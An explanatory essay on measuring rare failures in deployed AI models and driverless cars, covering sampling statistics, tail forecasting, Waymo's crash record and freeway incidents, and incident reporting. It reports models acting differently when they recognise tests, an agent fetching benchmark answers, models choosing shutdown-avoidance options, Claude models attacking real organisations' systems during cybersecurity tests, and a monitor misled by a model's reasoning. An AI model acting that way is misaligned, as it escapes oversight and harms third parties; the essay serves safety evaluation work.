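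Results for agents can also be reported by condition, with the harness, reasoning setting, wording and number of requests taking the place of camera and time lapse. Operators can set limits like Grother's capture envelope. For example, an airline might let an agent handle single changes to a booking in languages the airline has tested, and send everything else to staff.

Such limits are harder to define for language than for photos. Portraits vary in a fairly small number of ways that matter, and a tester can measure most of them. A request to a language model can concern anything, and two requests that look alike may need very different skills. Nobody can draw a random sample of everything people might ask, so the share each kind of request gets in the average is partly a guess. Logs of real use help, but people will find new uses for a model after the test.

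Correctness is also less clear for language models than for face recognition, where two photos either show the same person or do not, even if the label is wrong. People can reasonably disagree about whether a model should have refused a request or how cautious its medical advice should be. An apparent cluster of failures may therefore reflect the views of the voters or the biases of the judge model, so a tester should have several people mark a sample of the answers in it.

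The most serious difference is that a language model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas face recognition software has no information about why someone is comparing two photos. Anthropic found that many capable models could tell when an auditor was testing them, which can make them look safer than they are. Rewriting Petri's instructions and filtering out implausible messages led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models remarked on being tested, so about half of such cases remained. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced this.

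Making a test more realistic can also make its results harder to interpret. After the changes, several models took fewer unrequested actions. The researchers read the conversations and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among more ordinary material. The lower rate therefore didn't show that the models had become safer.

Agents can also score higher on ordinary benchmarks when they recognize the test. On GAIA, the agent could see the benchmark's name in file names, and in many cases it went straight to a website that held the answers. The Princeton team blocked these routes before publishing its final results. A tester who checked only the agent's answers, and not its actions, would count those tasks as successes.

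## Rare catastrophic failures and what testing can bound

A developer who tests a model 100,000 times without a failure can conclude, by the rule of three, that its failure rate is probably no higher than three in 100,000. At a billion uses a day, that rate would still allow up to 30,000 failures a day. Showing that the model fails no more than once a day would take about three billion tests without a failure, and the tests would need the same mix of cases as real use.

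The average error rate is even less informative when the rare failures are severe. Suppose 1% of uses end in a minor error that costs one cent, and one use in a billion ends in a disaster that costs $1 billion. On average, the minor errors cost a hundredth of a cent per use, while the disasters cost $1 per use, or 10,000 times as much. A test of 100,000 cases would contain about 1,000 minor errors and almost certainly no disasters.

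A model that rarely fails overall can still fail every time in a rare condition. If that condition arises once in a million uses, 100,000 random tests have a 90% chance of never including it. At a billion uses a day, the model would fail this way about 1,000 times a day.

### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Consider 10,000 copies that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and seven or more fail on the same day only about once in 33 years. But if a single condition causes every failure and reaches all the copies at once, nothing goes wrong for years, and then all 10,000 fail on the same day. Both cases average one failure a day, but the second would overwhelm staff who could handle seven failures at once.

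Shared weaknesses also limit what a large test can show. A thousand runs in one simulated office provide little evidence about how a system would perform in any other office, just as repeated recordings of one speaker provide little evidence about other speakers.

### Importance sampling

The tester who oversampled a badly placed camera and reweighted the results was using a simple form of importance sampling. If P(x) is how often case x occurs in real use and Q(x) is how often the tester picks it, the estimated failure rate from n tests is:

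(1/n) × sum over failed tests of P(x) / Q(x)

Suppose one driverless car trip in 100,000 meets a closed lane at night in heavy rain, and the car fails on 2% of those trips and on no others. The car's true failure rate is one in five million trips. The tester simulates 10,000 trips and draws half of them from this condition, which produces about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 10,000, which is one in five million. Random testing would need about 500 million trips to produce 100 failures.

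The method assumes that the tester samples every important kind of failure often enough. Suppose the car also fails on half of the trips where police are slowing the traffic, another one-in-100,000 condition, which nobody thought of. The true failure rate is then 26 times the estimate of one in five million. The 5,000 ordinary trips in the test have only about a 2.5% chance of including such a failure, so the tester will usually report the original estimate with a misleadingly narrow interval. If the test does include one, its weight of about 2 pushes the estimate to one in 5,000, almost 40 times too high.

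### Searching for failures in simulation

Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to find the dangerous conditions. At each step of a simulation, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as another driver braking or an error in a sensor reading. It gets a reward if the run ends in failure and a penalty for unlikely disturbances, and it uses the results to choose better disturbances in later runs. In effect, it looks for the failure with the highest value of:

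sum over steps of log P(disturbance)

The search looks for the most probable route to a failure. A crash that needs three independent disturbances, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a probability of one in 1,000. The search ranks it above a crash caused by a single one-in-100,000 disturbance, because the developer should fix the more probable crash first.

A search for failures produces examples, not a failure rate. The probability of one route to failure is only a lower limit on the total, since there may be many other routes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimising for failures in language models can find cases too rare ever to matter, and can miss common ones if it varies the wrong part of the input or gets stuck. A search in a simulator can also find a failure only if the simulator can produce the condition that causes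 it. If a simulator has no police cars, searching it won't reveal how a car reacts to them.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability of an output that is too rare to appear in a random sample. One reason to care about such outputs is that a change in the mix of inputs can make them much more common. Wu and Hilton used small language models that always choose the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), and inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. They compared two approaches:

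- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that lead to the rare output and weights them by how often they would occur.
- **Activation extrapolation** runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the scores it gives to possible outputs, and calculates how often the rare output would come top.

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were better than random sampling. But activation extrapolation can give an estimate above zero before anyone has found an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton argue that developers could train a model to lower such an estimate, which would extend the usual practice of training on failures that testers have found. They also conclude that stronger guarantees will need new methods.

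*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) extends this work to outputs that occur between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. It describes an extrapolation method called QLD, which divides the model's internal activity on each input into a part that favours the target output and a remainder. QLD then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the original inputs did.

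Mixing the parts in this way assumes that they vary independently. QLD removes any correlation between them, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If each part is extreme for one input in 10,000, QLD puts the rate at which both are extreme at about one in 100 million. But if one unusual kind of input, such as a failure pocket, makes both extreme together, the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000.

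### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model may give different answers to the same query, so a query that looks safe once may still be dangerous. Jones and colleagues therefore measure its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger number:

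1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a specific harmful answer.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to n queries by setting the share to 1/n, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.
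5. Convert the result back to a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line in step 3 is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. If that shape is the Gumbel, the line is approximately straight at high scores.

If a is −8 and b is −22.4, for example, the forecasts are:

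| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for larger sets. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

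| Forecast | Average error, extreme value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts appears to account for most of the average error. Larger tests improved the forecasts, with 86% falling within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Underestimating the risk can lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the extreme value method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

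The researchers also used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, to see which ones led it to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On questions where no test prompt made the bad option more likely than not, the forecasts were wrong by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

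The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones and that the ten riskiest show how the rest of the tail behaves. Suppose one query in 100,000 is in a language where the model's safeguards fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no queries in that language. The forecast for 100,000 queries would still be about 2%, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of them would have an elicitation probability of 90%. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they note that people who want harmful answers may adapt their queries to the model.

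*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a related approach. It estimates each query's risk and then calculates the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed a risk level τ:

1 − (share of queries at or below τ)ⁿ

If 0.1% of queries exceed the level, the chance that at least one of 1,000 will do so is 63%. But if no test query exceeds it, the observed share at or below the level is 100%, and the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of queries unless the tester extrapolates the tail. The experiment used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the risk from the other 70%. The queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. If paraphrases of the same original appeared in both sets, the prediction was easier than it would be for new queries.

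### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Driverless cars have provided evidence that a deployed system can have a low average error rate and still fail seriously in particular conditions. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. That would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years, so they concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

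Fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers, with roughly one death per 100 million miles on US roads. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Showing a 20% improvement is much harder. Over five billion miles, human drivers would have about 50 deaths and the better fleet about 40, but chance alone can easily change a count of that size by six or seven.

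A contributor to a system safety mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that nobody starts from complete ignorance, because engineers take many precautions before a car goes on the road. How confident a safe record should make someone depends heavily on how confident they were beforehand. Suppose a car either has no serious flaw or has one that causes a fatal crash every 100 million miles on average. After 100 million miles without a fatal crash, someone who was 90% confident that there was no flaw should be 96% confident, while someone who was 50% confident should be only 73% confident. Taking earlier confidence into account makes smaller amounts of driving useful, but the conclusion then depends more on the earlier engineering evidence, which may omit the same conditions as the road tests.

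### Waymo's average safety record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% (841) fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its cars have not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

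The size of the improvement depends on the kind of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, and many are probably the fault of the driver behind. In a separate analysis, *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

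That analysis is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, based on about 50 million driverless miles. Carrier Management (2026) gives the results by city: 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

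Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different periods and count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts its comparison for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both overall results still favour Waymo by a wide margin, so the average benefit is very likely real. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer cautions that the software keeps changing, so older versions drove many of those miles.

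### Repeated failures at freeway closures

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a recall over how the cars detected these zones and a federal report in June that listed more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. Waymo changed the software and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

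On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

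These failures have almost no effect on Waymo's safety figures. The comparison with human drivers covers surface streets only, because Waymo has too few freeway miles, and it counts only crashes. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, so it would not have counted even if the comparison had included freeways. There is also no failure rate for closures, because calculating one would require a count of the closures the cars handled correctly.

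Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and its average record is a good reason not to overreact. On surface streets, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so stopping the whole service would probably cause more injuries. Even the freeway pause may do some harm, because some passengers will ride with human drivers instead.

But the average does not justify leaving the freeway service unrestricted. The failures had a common, describable cause and continued after a fix, and three cars made the same mistake at the same place, as expected of cars running the same software. People may also be working on foot inside a closure. California restricted freeway driving and left the street service running, which addresses the concentrated failures and keeps most of the benefit. Before the cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show the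 DMV that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, which even another hundred million safe miles on city streets would not show.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. All four tests came from the same outside partner. They were exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target, and several conditions coincided:

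- The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.
- The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to target.
- The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, as is normal in such tests.
- Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic had never tested an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its permitted scope, though many of its ordinary tests included some of these conditions. If five conditions each appear in 5% of tests and are unrelated, all five appear together in about one test in three million. In this case the conditions were related, because one partner's faulty setup produced several of them at once. Multiplying separate probabilities can therefore make a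 dangerous combination look far rarer than it is.

The rate of the behaviour depends on which runs count as cases:

| Cases | Number | Runs with harmful behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Cybersecurity tests with possible internet access, from the first search | 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Simulated version of one incident, run with Claude Mythos 5 | 150 | 123 | 82% |

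The 82% comes from a simulation in which an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and a wider range of actions counted as harmful, so it is not the failure rate in the original conditions. The models were also right that the environment was fake. But the comparison shows that a behaviour can be almost absent from a huge collection of runs and still be common in a narrow set of conditions.

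Copies of the same model also failed in the same way in these incidents. Four of the seven runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, and all four attacked the same real company, whose name resembled the fictional target's. In its reasoning, the model identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened without the configuration error, but the error was not the only cause. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The UK AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, the testers had deliberately given it internet access. This kind of behaviour therefore does not require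 an accidental connection.

Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. In the simulated version of the incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These results can guide further training, but Anthropic expects its tests to still have other gaps.

### Incident reports

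Real use includes conditions that no tester thought of, at their true frequencies. A model with a billion daily uses handles 10,000 times as many cases on its first day as a 100,000-case test covers. The developer learns from these cases only if someone notices the failures and records enough detail to find what they have in common.

US regulators require companies to report crashes of driverless cars, including minor ones. IIHS found that the federal monitoring system needs improvement. Its researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. They also had to classify the written crash reports by hand, which they consider unsustainable as the number of cars grows.

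A language model's failure may leave no visible damage, so the developer has to search its records to find it. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Developers can therefore learn what to look for from another company's report. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident from January, which came to light only in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million the scan flagged.

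Using one model to check another can add another shared weakness. An existing Anthropic monitor that also uses a Claude model would have flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the written reasoning in the transcript led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Other safeguards, including the filters on Anthropic's released models, would have stopped the run.

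### Near misses

Waiting for the first catastrophic failure before acting may mean acting too late. Near misses are more common and can reveal the same cause. California, for example, responded to entries into closed work zones. If one in 50 such entries injured someone, a regulator who counted only injuries would wait for about 50 entries, on average, before seeing an injury.

A near miss may have ended well only by luck. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after it concluded the target was real. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. A developer should therefore investigate such a case almost as seriously as if the attack had gone ahead.

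With language models, developers can also track a more continuous measure. Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest elicitation probability among real queries. If it rises from 0.1% to 2%, the developer has a warning even if no user has yet received a harmful answer. New kinds of query enter the forecast as people start to use them, which partly makes up for their absence from the original test.

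### Staged release

A staged release exposes a system to new conditions while limiting how many people a failure can affect. If a model always fails in a condition that arises once in a million uses, releasing it to 1% of a billion daily uses would cause about ten failures on the first day instead of 1,000, and ten may be enough to find the cause. But if a single failure would be catastrophic, even the first stage needs other safeguards.

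California requires companies to test driverless cars with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to offer a service. According to a California State Assembly document, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver and six have permits to test without one. Under rules the state approved in April 2026, light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so the required miles can expose obvious faults but are too few to show that a car is safer than a person.

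Each stage provides evidence only about the conditions it includes. Years of rides on city streets could not show how Waymo's cars would handle a closed freeway. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so its first winter in a snowy city would need a new stage with few cars, however good the average had been.
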